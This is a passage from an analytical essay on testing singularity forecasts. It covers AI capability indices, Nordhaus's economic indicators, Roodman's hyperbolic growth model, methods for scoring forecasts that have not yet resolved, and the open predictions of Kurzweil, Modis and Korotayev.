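where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the fit can place all of them on one scale, including models that never took a test in common. The published index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

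The record rose by about 6 points a year among models without explicit reasoning. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, it has risen by 14 points a year in a nearly straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to this index and three other measures. It fitted each curve to the early data and scored the curve's predictions for the following six months.

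Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and two separate straight lines, one for each type of model, predicted them best overall. But several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the researchers could not determine a growth rate. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and companies have focused their training. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration.

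A rise from 6 to 14 points a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that only leftover gains remain. It fits better with growth through small advances, with one change of pace. It doesn't show that the pace is still increasing, which a hyperbolic forecast requires.

Whether progress looks steady also depends on the unit. METR's measure of task length is closely related to the index. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, and by their conversion a rise of that size multiplies task length by 7.6. Linear growth in capability on their scale therefore corresponds to exponential growth in task length, with a doubling time of about four months.

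This complicates the test for runaway growth proposed in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025). The test involves estimating how the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached, and an exponent above 1 would indicate a possible singularity. Progress that follows a straight line on the index has an exponent of 0, because its speed is the same at every level, but the same progress has an exponent of 1 when expressed in task length. The test is therefore meaningful only if the unit is fixed before anyone looks at the data. The paper does specify a unit, based on the logarithm of the error rate.

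METR's measure is also sensitive to single results. *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal newsletter, projected a task length of 10.7 hours for February 2026 but then recorded 14.5 hours, about a third more. After this one result, its author switched to an accelerating curve, which raised the projection for December more than fivefold, from 53 hours to 283.

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method could detect a new acceleration in the index. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that contained none. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or 2.6. In the real data, it detected an acceleration in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast.

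A possible new break in the trend appeared in November 2026, when Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The trend line fitted in September had predicted about 168 by then, with a 90 per cent range of 164 to 174. If the old trend still held, about one new record-setter in twenty would score that high, so this one result is suggestive at most. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed also suggests a break, but it is hard to check because, as Globaia notes, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

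### Changes beneath a steady index

The index can rise in a straight line even while the way AI works changes greatly. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) counts at least four changes of dominant method between 2018 and 2026. Developers went from training a separate model for each task to prompting general ones, then to training with human feedback, and then to models that reason and use tools. Several of these changes could be called milestones, but only the arrival of reasoning models left an obvious bend in Epoch AI's record.

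The index also doesn't measure how much computing the progress required. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides the rise in the best models' test scores among greater scale, shared technical progress and the methods of particular companies. Scale explains more than the whole rise, so the other components together came out slightly negative. If developers have to use several times more computing each year to gain the same number of points, returns could be diminishing even while scores rise steadily. Scores would then rise more slowly once money or electricity ran short, and earlier scores would show no sign of the coming slowdown.

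A small rise in an average score can also hide a large change on particular tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) breaks down the gains between generations of models by task. Newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks that earlier models had never solved, and by succeeding more consistently. They did not reliably need less text to reach an answer. Someone who needs one of those harder tasks done may now be able to use a model for it, even if solving that task adds little to the average.

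For example, the scores of released models gave no sign that OpenAI's solution of the Millennium problem about fluid flow was close. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, the record score was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had set in June, nearly three points below the trend line. OpenAI published the solution a week later, decades sooner than the typical researcher had expected. The system behind it was unreleased, so the index could not have included it.

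## Looking for acceleration in economic data

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to test a singularity forecast before its date arrives. If machines are about to transform the economy, some statistics should start to change beforehand, and a model can show which ones. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he built such a model and checked its predictions against US data. He defined an economic singularity as the time when output starts to grow by more than 20 per cent a year.

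### Why substitution decides the outcome

By Nordhaus's measure, the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2012. This doesn't necessarily speed up the whole economy, because most goods also need labour, energy and materials. A bakery still has to pay for bakers and flour, so cheaper computing will hardly lower the price of bread unless it can replace them.

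The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, firms use about σ per cent more of it relative to labour. When σ is above 1, the quantity rises by more than the price falls, so computing's share of spending grows. When σ is below 1, its share shrinks, and growth comes to depend on the inputs that improve slowly.

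In Nordhaus's main model, labour (L) and information capital (K) produce a single good, and the quality of the capital (A) improves at a steady rate. Writing g for a growth rate and α for capital's share of income, output grows at

g(Y) = α · [g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α) · g(L)

Suppose the number of workers is constant and effective capital, AK, grows by 15 per cent a year. Output then grows by 6 per cent a year if capital's share is 40 per cent, and by 12 per cent if it is 80 per cent. The extra output pays for more capital, which raises growth again.

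Whether capital's share rises depends on σ. If σ is constant,

α / (1 − α) is proportional to (AK/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

If the capital share starts at 40 per cent and effective capital per worker grows tenfold, the share rises to 51 per cent when σ is 1.25, stays at 40 per cent when σ is 1, and falls to 27 per cent when σ is 0.8.

With σ above 1, capital's share approaches 100 per cent and the growth rate eventually grows exponentially. Output then follows a double exponential, like Kurzweil's computing curve, but stays finite at every date, so Nordhaus needs a growth threshold such as 20 per cent. In his simulation, σ is 1.25 and the quality of capital improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth passes 20 per cent when capital's share passes 80 per cent, and it goes off his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rise steeply, even as labour's share of income shrinks.

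### Seven tests or six

The 2015 paper contains seven tests, one of demand and six of production. The demand test is whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest.

| Quantity | Expected near a singularity | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending share of goods with falling relative prices | Rises | Fell slightly, 1929–2012 | Failed |
| Productivity growth | Rises | Averaged 1.3% a year, 1949–2014, with a slight decline | Failed |
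| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rose 0.47 points a year from 2000 | Passed; reaches 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls ever faster | Fell 1.4% a year in 1960–90, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–12 | Failed |
| Capital per unit of output | Rises fast | Fell 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% a year in the same periods | Failed |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | 4.6% in 1960, 9.1% in 1990, 10.1% in 2012 | Passed; more than 100 years away |
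| Wage growth | Rises | 1.8% a year in 1960–90, 2.0% in 1990–2000, 1.1% in 2000–13 | Failed |

The figures for information capital combine information-processing equipment with intellectual property. They overstate information capital's share because intellectual property includes all research and development. At its average growth rate since 1960, this combined share would take nearly 140 years to reach 80 per cent.

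Summaries disagree about the number of tests partly because some leave out the demand test. *Failed Singularity Model* counts four failures in six. They also disagree because Nordhaus changed the list when he revised the paper. He dropped capital-goods prices and wages, and added a direct estimate of σ and a check for errors in the statistics. The revision has six production tests and a separate demand test. Two of the production tests passed weakly, three failed and one was ambiguous, and the demand test failed again.

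The evidence was ambiguous on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which must be above 1 for the model to produce explosive growth. Published estimates for capital and labour ranged from about 0.7 to 1.25. Nordhaus's own estimate for 1948 to 2014 was 1.08 if technology had favoured neither input and 0.66 if he allowed for a steady bias. The data could not show whether σ was above 1.

Nordhaus concluded in 2015 that the singularity was not near. In the published version (Nordhaus, 2021), he reached the same conclusion, which he called tentative, and offered the tests as an early warning.

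The five failures out of seven are weaker evidence than they would be if the tests were independent. Wages tend to follow productivity, so a single slowdown after 2000 can cause both of those tests to fail. The two passes are weak evidence too, since capital's share can rise for reasons unrelated to computers, such as housing costs. The dates are weaker still, because Nordhaus got 2100 by extending a straight line, and under the theory he was testing, growth will not stay on its old line.

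### Twelve indicators in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) continues the exercise with twelve indicators, keeping three of Nordhaus's tests and adding several others. It found no decisive evidence of transformation as of 1 July 2026.

| Indicator | State in July 2026 | Evidence of transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth (two measures) | No break from recent levels | Neutral |
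| Capital's share of income | Long rise continues | Strong |
| Software and R&D as a share of business assets | Long rise continues | Strong |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Back to levels of the early 2000s | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Rising again since the pandemic | Mild |
| Output growth | Near its historical average | Neutral |
| Real interest rates | High, but not clearly outside the past range | Mild |
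| Capital's share along the supply chain (two measures) | Flat or slightly falling | Neutral |
| Electricity generation | Growing slightly faster than average | Mild |
| Total energy use | Growing at about its average rate | Neutral |

To rate an indicator, the Lab fits a trend to its data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It then simulates what would have followed if the series had stayed level from 2010, apart from its usual fluctuations. A reading above 95 per cent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between 80 and 95 per cent as mild. A series that was already rising before 2010 and simply kept rising can therefore count as strong evidence, and the Lab's notes describe both strong indicators this way. Anyone who expected the old trends to continue would have predicted the same readings, so they are little evidence for a singularity.

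The Lab dropped three of the tests in Nordhaus's final list. It found σ too hard to estimate regularly, and it has no regular data yet on output that the official accounts miss. It dropped capital per unit of output because it is unclear whether acceleration should raise or lower that ratio. Companies may buy many machines before the machines raise output much, but later each machine should produce increasing amounts. Nordhaus's own algebra supports this objection, since output per unit of capital, before any adjustment for quality, rises without limit near his singularity.

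Capital-goods prices, one of the two tests that Nordhaus dropped, are currently rising for some goods, whereas the test looks for a fall. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that building data centres has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs. They also find that AI has had small, mixed effects on the labour market, and they attribute the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

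Among the Lab's additions, the supply-chain measure comes closest to testing the mechanism in the model. It traces a dollar spent on a product, such as a computer, back through every supplier and measures the share that goes to the owners of capital instead of workers. A share of 100 per cent would mean that machines were making machines with no human labour. The share for electronics is flat or slightly down, and the highest share for any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

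Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should respond before growth accelerates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. But *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) presents a model in which expected long-run growth of about 7 per cent a year raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point. The boom in the model is so uncertain that people still want safe savings, and the return that investors demand on shares rises by about three percentage points instead. A modest rise in the safe rate could therefore reflect either a huge expected boom or ordinary causes. Nordhaus expected real rates to fall to zero as growth accelerated, the opposite of the Lab's prediction, so anyone using this indicator has to say first whether they expect rates to rise or fall.

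Wachter and Wachter prefer to look at investment. Five technology companies spent $155 billion on equipment and buildings in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are forecast to spend $755 billion in 2026, or 2.4 per cent of US output. Investment in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 per cent. Wachter and Wachter infer from the companies' willingness to spend this much that AI could add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total growth by 2030. But the spending reflects the companies' expectations, which can be wrong. It also counts towards output while the data centres are being built, whether or not they later prove profitable.

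### What the statistics may miss

In 2001, Kurzweil thought the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year, according to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a paper from the American think tank FAI. From 2002 to 2024, it grew that fast only in 2004 and 2021. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil explained the ordinary growth figures by arguing that gross domestic product (GDP) leaves out most of the value of free digital services. He cited an estimate that social media gave American users benefits worth more than $1 trillion a year, compared with $36 billion in recorded advertising revenue.

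Even if we accept that estimate, it is too small to hide a singularity. A trillion dollars was about 5 per cent of US GDP in 2019. Spread over the 15 years since Facebook began, it adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth.

Nordhaus had considered the same objection. In 2002 businesses bought 77 per cent of information technology goods and services. If statisticians undervalue the software an airline buys, the gain still shows up when the airline carries more passengers with the same planes and staff. Large gains can go unmeasured only in the information technology that consumers buy, which is about 2.5 per cent of GDP. Nordhaus supposed that official figures understate productivity growth in these products by 10 per cent a year, and put the effect on the whole economy at 0.025 percentage points. He seems to have misplaced a decimal point, because 2.5 per cent of 10 per cent is 0.25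 points. That is a substantial correction to productivity growth of 1.3 per cent, but it leaves growth far below 20 per cent.

This problem has less effect on capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital, since both compare sums of money and can be calculated without estimating how much better phones have become. The tests based on these two shares were also the only ones that passed, but at the pace the shares were changing, the singularity was still a century away.

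*Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports that Michael Spence, another Nobel laureate in economics, goes further and thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. He may be right about the effect on people's lives, but a forecaster who predicts 20 per cent annual growth cannot use this defence, because the prediction is about the statistics.

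### Signs that come late

A better objection is that signs of acceleration may appear only shortly before the predicted breakthrough. Businesses took decades to reorganise around electricity, and computers had little visible effect on US growth until the 1990s. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argues that the AI boom will not appear in productivity figures until companies stop using AI mainly to cut costs and start building with it.

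*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how abrupt the change could be. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. US growth reaches 15 per cent a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. At the pace Nordhaus measured after 2000, a 15-point shift would take 32 years. If this scenario is right, nearly all the evidence will arrive in its last few years, and Nordhaus's tests would have given no useful warning in 2015 or 2021. In the paper's modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, so today's unremarkable figures are consistent with both scenarios.

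The lag defence explains why nothing has happened yet, but it also leaves less reason to expect the event soon. If companies need decades to reorganise, a forecaster should add those decades to the predicted date.

### Roodman's earlier date

Nordhaus's tests used American data that went back no further than 1890. In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. His model is a hyperbola with random shocks, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to output raised to a power of about 0.55. Each doubling of output therefore makes growth about 46 per cent faster. In the median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047, half a century before Nordhaus's earliest date.

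Open Philanthropy's researchers also had other reasons to think an early date possible. Their report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* cites a colleague's draft estimate of about a 50 per cent chance that AI will push world growth to 20 or 30 per cent a year by 2050.

The recent data fit Roodman's curve badly. The time left on a hyperbola is 1/(εg), by the formula given earlier, where ε is 0.55 in this case. For the smooth curve to reach infinity in 2047, growth in 2019 would have had to be about 6.5 per cent a year. It was about 3 per cent, which implies that the curve would reach infinity 61 years later, in 2080.

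A participant in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, reached a similar figure by different reasoning. Slow periods tend to persist, and Roodman's model ignores this. The participant roughly guessed that allowing for about 40 years of relative stagnation would delay the singularity by at least 20 to 40 years. The same participant suspected that population growth drove the historical acceleration, and this growth is slowing, as the failure of the 1960 population formula showed. But the participant did not trust Nordhaus's method more than Roodman's, because Nordhaus's relies on a short record and stronger assumptions about how technology works.

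### How much ordinary growth counts

If growth would speed up well before a singularity, ordinary growth is strong evidence against a near singularity but only weak evidence against a distant one. The table uses Roodman's exponent to estimate roughly how strong the evidence is. It compares a curve like his with a forecast of steady 3 per cent growth, assuming that world growth averaged over a few years typically differs from either forecast by 1.5 percentage points. The last column allows for a one in three chance that growth stays ordinary until the final few years, as in an abrupt AI scenario.

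| Years until the predicted singularity | Growth expected now | Bayes factor against it if growth is 3% | Factor if signs may come late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 4.5% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 6.1% | 8 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 9.1% | over 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 18% | over 1,000 | 3.0 |

When Nordhaus published his first results, Kurzweil's 2045 was 30 years away. On these assumptions, ordinary growth counted against a smooth acceleration to that date by a factor of 8, but by only 2.4 once late signs were allowed for. By the end of 2026, the date is 19 years away and the smooth version is almost ruled out, yet the combined factor has barely changed, because it can never exceed one divided by the probability of late signs. For someone who gives late signs an 80 per cent chance, the limit is 1.25, so ordinary growth is almost no evidence against the forecast until the last few years.

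In those years, economic data can test the forecast. FAI fitted a simple model to US quarterly growth since late 2020 and found that a single quarter at an annual rate of 10 per cent would fall outside the model's 99 per cent range, while one at 5 per cent would not. The Stanford Lab averages each indicator over a year, so its tracker would show a sudden jump somewhat later. Even with that delay, US growth still at about 2 per cent throughout 2030, with labour's share near 60 per cent, would refute Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

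## Criteria for a fair test, applied to forecasts still open

Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario is easy to test because it gives a growth rate, a labour share and a year. Most singularity forecasts are less definite. To test one fairly, we need:

- a date or, better, a probability for each year, because no number of empty years contradicts a forecast that has neither
- a fixed definition of the event, so that nobody can fit the forecast to whatever happened
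- a rival model that predicts something different for the same years, because an outcome that both models lead us to expect can't favour either
- enough elapsed time to tell the two apart, because rival forecasts often agree about the first few years
- an allowance for lateness that the forecaster sets in advance, since one set afterwards tends to grow with the delay
- the same rules for early and late events, so that AI arriving ten years before Modis's logistic date counts as a ten-year error, just as a delay would
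- a judge with no stake in the result, because somebody has to decide whether the event occurred

### Why "some day" is not enough

The philosopher of science Karl Popper explained why a forecast needs a date. One discovery can prove that something exists, but a failed search can't disprove it unless the claim limits where or when to look. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives "unicorns exist" as an example. Popper's own example was the claim that some sequence of Latin verses, spoken in the right way at the right time and place, makes the Devil appear. A million failed attempts would not refute it. "The singularity will come some day" has the same form, because however many years pass without a singularity, one could still come later.

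A forecast with a time limit can be refuted once the limit passes. The claim "all men die" sets no limit, so a living man of 120 is no evidence against it. If the claim were "all men die by the age of 150", a living man of 151 would refute it.

The limit also has to be set before the evidence comes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his demand that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". He was criticising psychoanalysts, whose theories seemed to him compatible with anything a patient might do. He thought Marxism had begun with real predictions, but that its defenders added new assumptions to rescue it when those predictions failed. Lakatos called this kind of unjustified repair degenerating.

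Popper compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict. Jurors decide what happened under rules set by others, and a higher court can overturn their decision. The finding that no milestone occurred between 2009 and 2021 is such a verdict, but Modis both reached it and reviewed it himself when he later added AI to the list.

Growth-based forecasts would probably not have satisfied Popper, even if they gave precise dates. He argued that astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and that human history is neither. A trend, unlike a law, lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. For example, Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster's 1960 population formula had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. Popper also argued that a society cannot predict its own future knowledge, and so cannot predict a history that depends on that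 knowledge.

This last argument rules out only describing a discovery in advance, not estimating how often discoveries occur. A fire insurer can set a premium without knowing which houses will burn. Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of technologies, with a measured margin of error, without knowing which inventions would lower them. But the point about conditions is sound. A forecaster should list the conditions at the start, and the forecast should be void only if one of them fails.

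Lakatos doubted that a single failed prediction is ever enough to overturn a major theory. He argued that if astronomers had looked for Neptune in 1846 and found nothing, they would have kept Newton's physics and blamed the atmosphere or an asteroid belt that hid the planet. They would have been right to keep it, at least for a while. A fair test therefore allows for some delay, rather than treating the first missed date as a refutation, and checks whether a rival forecast did better.

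### Tests that could have caught the mistake

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably, not just possibly, have exposed any error in the claim. For example, a smoke alarm's silence is not evidence of safety if its battery is flat.

In 1987 Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. World population was indeed slightly above the 1960 formula's figure, so the predicted doomsday seemed, if anything, to be coming early. But the total would have been almost the same whether growth was about to speed up or slow down. The growth rate was a better test, and it had already departed from the formula. Later checks were even easier because, as Shendruk notes, the formula had the population doubling every five years by 2016.

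The 26 years without a milestone also tested Modis's exponential curve much more severely than his logistic. With fairly regular waits between milestones, a stretch that long had a probability of 5 per cent on the exponential and 71 per cent on the logistic. If there is no bell curve and milestones arrive every 46 years on average, like the two before AI, the probability was 81 per cent. The logistic would therefore very likely have passed the test even if its central claim, that complexity peaks and declines, were false.

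Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, recommended testing a theory by those of its consequences that contradict the accepted view. Modis's bell curve implies that the gaps between milestones will lengthen, which contradicts a steady pace. On his own dates, this can't be observed before about 2077, when the gap after a milestone in 2050 would exceed the 27 years before it.

### Scoring a forecast before its event

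We can compare two forecasters before the predicted event occurs. If each has given a probability for every period, we can work out how likely each thought it was that the event would not have happened by now, and score that.

Suppose that in 2020 Ann and Ben estimated when a new metro line would open.

| Opening | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–23 | 40% | 10% |
| 2024–26 | 30% | 20% |
| 2027–29 | 20% | 30% |
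| 2030 or later, or never | 10% | 40% |

At the end of 2026 the line is still closed. Ann had given this outcome 30 per cent and Ben 70 per cent. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what we have observed:

Ann: ln 0.3 = −1.20

Ben: ln 0.7 = −0.36

A score closer to zero is better, so Ben leads by 0.85. This lead is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between them, 0.7/0.3.

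If the line then opens in 2028, the scores become ln 0.2 and ln 0.3, or −1.61 and −1.20, and Ben's lead shrinks to 0.41. It shrinks because Ann had put two thirds of her remaining probability after 2026 on the next three years, while Ben had put only three sevenths of his there. If the line is still closed at the end of 2029, Ben's lead grows to 1.39. An opening in 2022 would have put Ann ahead by the same amount, so the rule treats early and late events alike.

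Medical statisticians have long used this method, because some patients are still alive when a trial ends and researchers can't simply leave them out. The method also rewards honest forecasts. A forecaster who believes that "not by now" has a 70 per cent chance expects a score of −0.61 for saying so. Saying 90 per cent instead lowers it to −0.76.

However, the date of the check must not depend on how the forecasts are doing. Otherwise, Ann's supporters could call for a verdict just after a good year for her. The same problem arises in a clinical trial when patients drop out because they feel worse.

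Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who was certain the event would have happened by now scores minus infinity, and no later forecast can offset that. A milder rule takes the probability the forecaster gave to the event having happened by each check date and squares it if the event has not happened. We then add up the squares, and a lower total is better. With checks at the end of 2023 and 2026, Ann gets 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65 and Ben gets 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. Once the line opens, we instead square the difference between the probability and 1.

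Averaging the timing errors of events that have happened can't replace either rule, because the average leaves out the events that haven't happened. If a forecaster predicts ten events for 2025, and two happen that year but the other eight never do, the average timing error is zero.

We can't score a forecast that gives only a date until someone adds a range of uncertainty around it. For example, we can't tell from Kurzweil's "2029" what probability he gave to "not by 2026". We could assume the seven-year spread typical of fitted trends, but then we would partly be scoring our own assumption.

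### What would count against the open forecasts

Korotayev's forecast, like Kurzweil's two dates and Modis's next milestone, is still open, and its dates are close. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, he calculates singularity dates of 2029 from Modis's list and 2027 from Panov's. He expects these dates to mark a turning point after which development slows, not an explosion.

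None of these forecasters published an allowance for lateness, so the table includes one. Each late limit, except those for the bet and Korotayev's forecast, is the year by which a sound forecast would have had about a nine in ten chance of coming true. Kurzweil's limits are based on the spread of fitted-trend forecasts. The milestone limits are based on the fairly regular waits described earlier, with the same 5 per cent chance of a very long delay.

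| Forecast | What would count against it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029 | No computer has passed the test in his bet with Kapor | End of 2029 for the bet, about 2040 for the forecast |
| Kurzweil: singularity in 2045 | Output has never grown by 20 per cent in a year | About 2056 |
| Korotayev: turning point near 2027–2029, then slower development | World output grows by more than 5 per cent a year on average in the 2030s, or two more milestones arrive by 2050 | End of 2039, or 2050 |
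| Modis: next milestone in 2050–2052 | A milestone arrives much too early, or none arrives | Before 2035, or by about 2077 |
| Exponential rival, old schedule of intervals: 2029 | No milestone | About 2035 |
| Exponential rival, 28-year gap shortened by the old ratio: 2036 | No milestone | About 2048 |

Kurzweil's bet has the clearest event definition of the six. Three judges each hold two-hour conversations with the computer and with three people, and the computer has to fool at least two of the judges, among other conditions. If no computer has passed by the end of 2029, he loses the bet, but the forecast stays open for longer. About half of all sound forecasts are still unfulfilled on their date, so missing the date would at most halve the odds that his is sound. The 2040 limit for the forecast is generous, since using the narrower margin from transistor prices would move it to about 2034.

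The year 2029 also shows why a forecast needs to specify the event it predicts. Korotayev remarks that the date he calculated is identical to the one Kurzweil had most recently proposed. But he explains in a footnote that Kurzweil's date was for human immortality, which Korotayev thinks could count as a kind of singularity. If human-level AI, immortality and a bend in the curve of history all count, a forecast for 2029 can come true in three different ways.

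People have not agreed on what event would fulfil Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045. Nobody has a unit for measuring whether human intelligence has grown a billionfold, so the table uses Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent economic growth, which Kurzweil never accepted. His forecast of human-level AI in 2029 can be checked earlier, and he put the singularity 16 years after it. If human-level AI arrives five years late, in 2034, and he keeps that interval, the singularity moves to 2050, and he should say so in 2034 instead of waiting for 2045. If human-level AI arrives two years early, the same rule moves the singularity to 2043.

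### Korotayev's turning point

On the curve that Korotayev fitted to Modis's list, a milestone that falls x years before 2029 is followed by another after x/2.054 years. The Internet came in 1995, with 34 years left, so the next milestone was due 16.6 years later, in 2011. The next three were due in 2020, 2024 and 2026. At most one of the four has occurred, so the curve, taken literally, has done about as badly as Modis's exponential.

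The Russian scholar Akop Nazaretyan took such curves as grounds to expect an upheaval around the middle of the century. Korotayev disagrees because world population stopped following its own hyperbola in the early 1970s and then grew more and more slowly. He thinks development in general also began to slow a few decades before 2027. Rocha attributes a similar view to von Foerster, who expected some natural or social "people-stat" to hold population down long before it became infinite.

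But no real quantity becomes infinite, so growth has to leave any hyperbolic curve before the date when the curve reaches infinity. The prediction that growth would do this before 2029 was certain to be right and deserves no credit. Only Korotayev's further claim, that the pace will keep falling in the long term, could turn out to be wrong, and he gives no figure or deadline for it. The 5 per cent in the table is roughly the average growth rate of world output from 1950 to 1973, just before the turning point he identifies, so a decade of faster growth would be hard to call a slowdown.

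Modis's and Panov's lists agree more closely on the singularity date than on the events leading up to it. Modis's list has 27 milestones in the version Korotayev used, and Panov's has about 20. Korotayev found only one event that both men name and date in roughly the same way, and he attributes the near-identical singularity dates largely to coincidence.

The dates also depend on the method. Panov had applied a different calculation to his own list and found a singularity in 2004, 23 years before Korotayev's. Sergey Grinchenko used another series and found one in 1981, which he likewise read as the start of a slowdown. In 1909, the American historian Henry Adams calculated two dates, 1921 and 2025. To reflect this spread, a probability curve for the turning point would have to cover several decades.

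Korotayev offers a measurable driver, world population. He points out that the pace of great events rose in proportion to population, perhaps because more people means more inventors. Population also grew by a factor of about 2.7 from each event on Panov's list to the next. These two rules gave the same timing for events while population grew hyperbolically, but they no longer do.

If the pace of great events is proportional to population, today's 8.3 billion people should, with his constants, produce one about every 14 years, with no slowdown until the population shrinks. If each event instead needs a 2.7-fold rise in population, the one after Panov's "information revolution" of 1950 was due at 6.7 billion people, in the mid-2000s. The next would need about 18 billion, and the United Nations expects a peak of little more than 10 billion, so this second rule predicts no further events.

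The explanation about inventors fits the first rule, but the long-term slowdown fits the second much better. A run of great events at 14-year intervals would be evidence for the explanation about inventors and against the slowdown. Both rules would lose their basis if AI systems came to do most research, because we could no longer infer the number of inventors from the number of people.

### The next milestone: 2029, 2036 or about 2051

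We can write down the competing forecasts for Modis's next milestone now. His two fits give 2050 and 2052. A defender of the exponential could continue from AI in 2023 in two ways. The first treats AI's lateness as a single accident and keeps the old schedule. In the table Modis published in 2022, the interval after the first new milestone is about six and a half years, which leads to 2029. The second accepts the 28-year gap as real and multiplies it by the old ratio of 0.47, which gives an interval of about 13 years and leads to 2036.

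The two versions soon diverge. The old schedule puts infinitely many milestones before about 2035, and the adjusted one puts them before about 2048. Both dates fall before Modis's next milestone. A defender has to choose a version now, because anyone who holds both can switch to 2036 when the 2029 prediction fails.

The next table gives the chance that no milestone has followed AI by each year, on the same assumptions as the limits above.

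| Year | Exponential, 2029 | Exponential, 2036 | Modis, about 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 38% | 84% | 98% |
| 2035 | 10% | 53% | 91% |
| 2040 | 6% | 28% | 78% |
| 2050 | 5% | 9% | 49% |

If no milestone has come by 2035, the Bayes factor in favour of Modis's forecast will be about 9 against the 2029 version but only 1.7 against the 2036 version. Even if none has come by 2050, the factor against the 2036 version will be less than 6. A lack of milestones distinguishes Modis's forecast from the 2036 version very slowly, so a verdict before the 2040s would be premature.

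The arrival of a milestone would be more informative. One before about 2032 would favour the 2029 version over both others, one between 2032 and 2041 would favour the 2036 version, and one from 2042 onwards would favour Modis. For example, a milestone in 2030 would favour the 2029 version over Modis by a factor of about 12. One in 2038 would be within his margin for an early event but would still favour the 2036 version.

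These dates all assume that AI stays on the list. If independent judges remove it, the three forecasts no longer apply, and Modis's 2002 logistic forecast of 2033 applies again. The judges should decide this before 2029, while nobody knows which side the decision will help. They don't need to wait decades to judge a new milestone's importance, at least when testing Modis, who maintains that people recognised most milestones instantly.

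Modis has also made a claim that we can check much sooner. In his 2025 paper, he puts the peak of world population growth in 1997 and the peak of complexity about 25 years later, roughly the time a newborn takes to start contributing. He concludes that innovation declines 25 years after population growth does, so it should have been falling since about 2022. This claim has a date but still lacks a fixed event, because he names no measure of innovation. Epoch AI's index has risen steadily since 2024, which is evidence against the claim, although AI is only one field. If Modis and a critic agreed now on a broader measure, ten years of data would test the idea behind his bell curve long before 2050.
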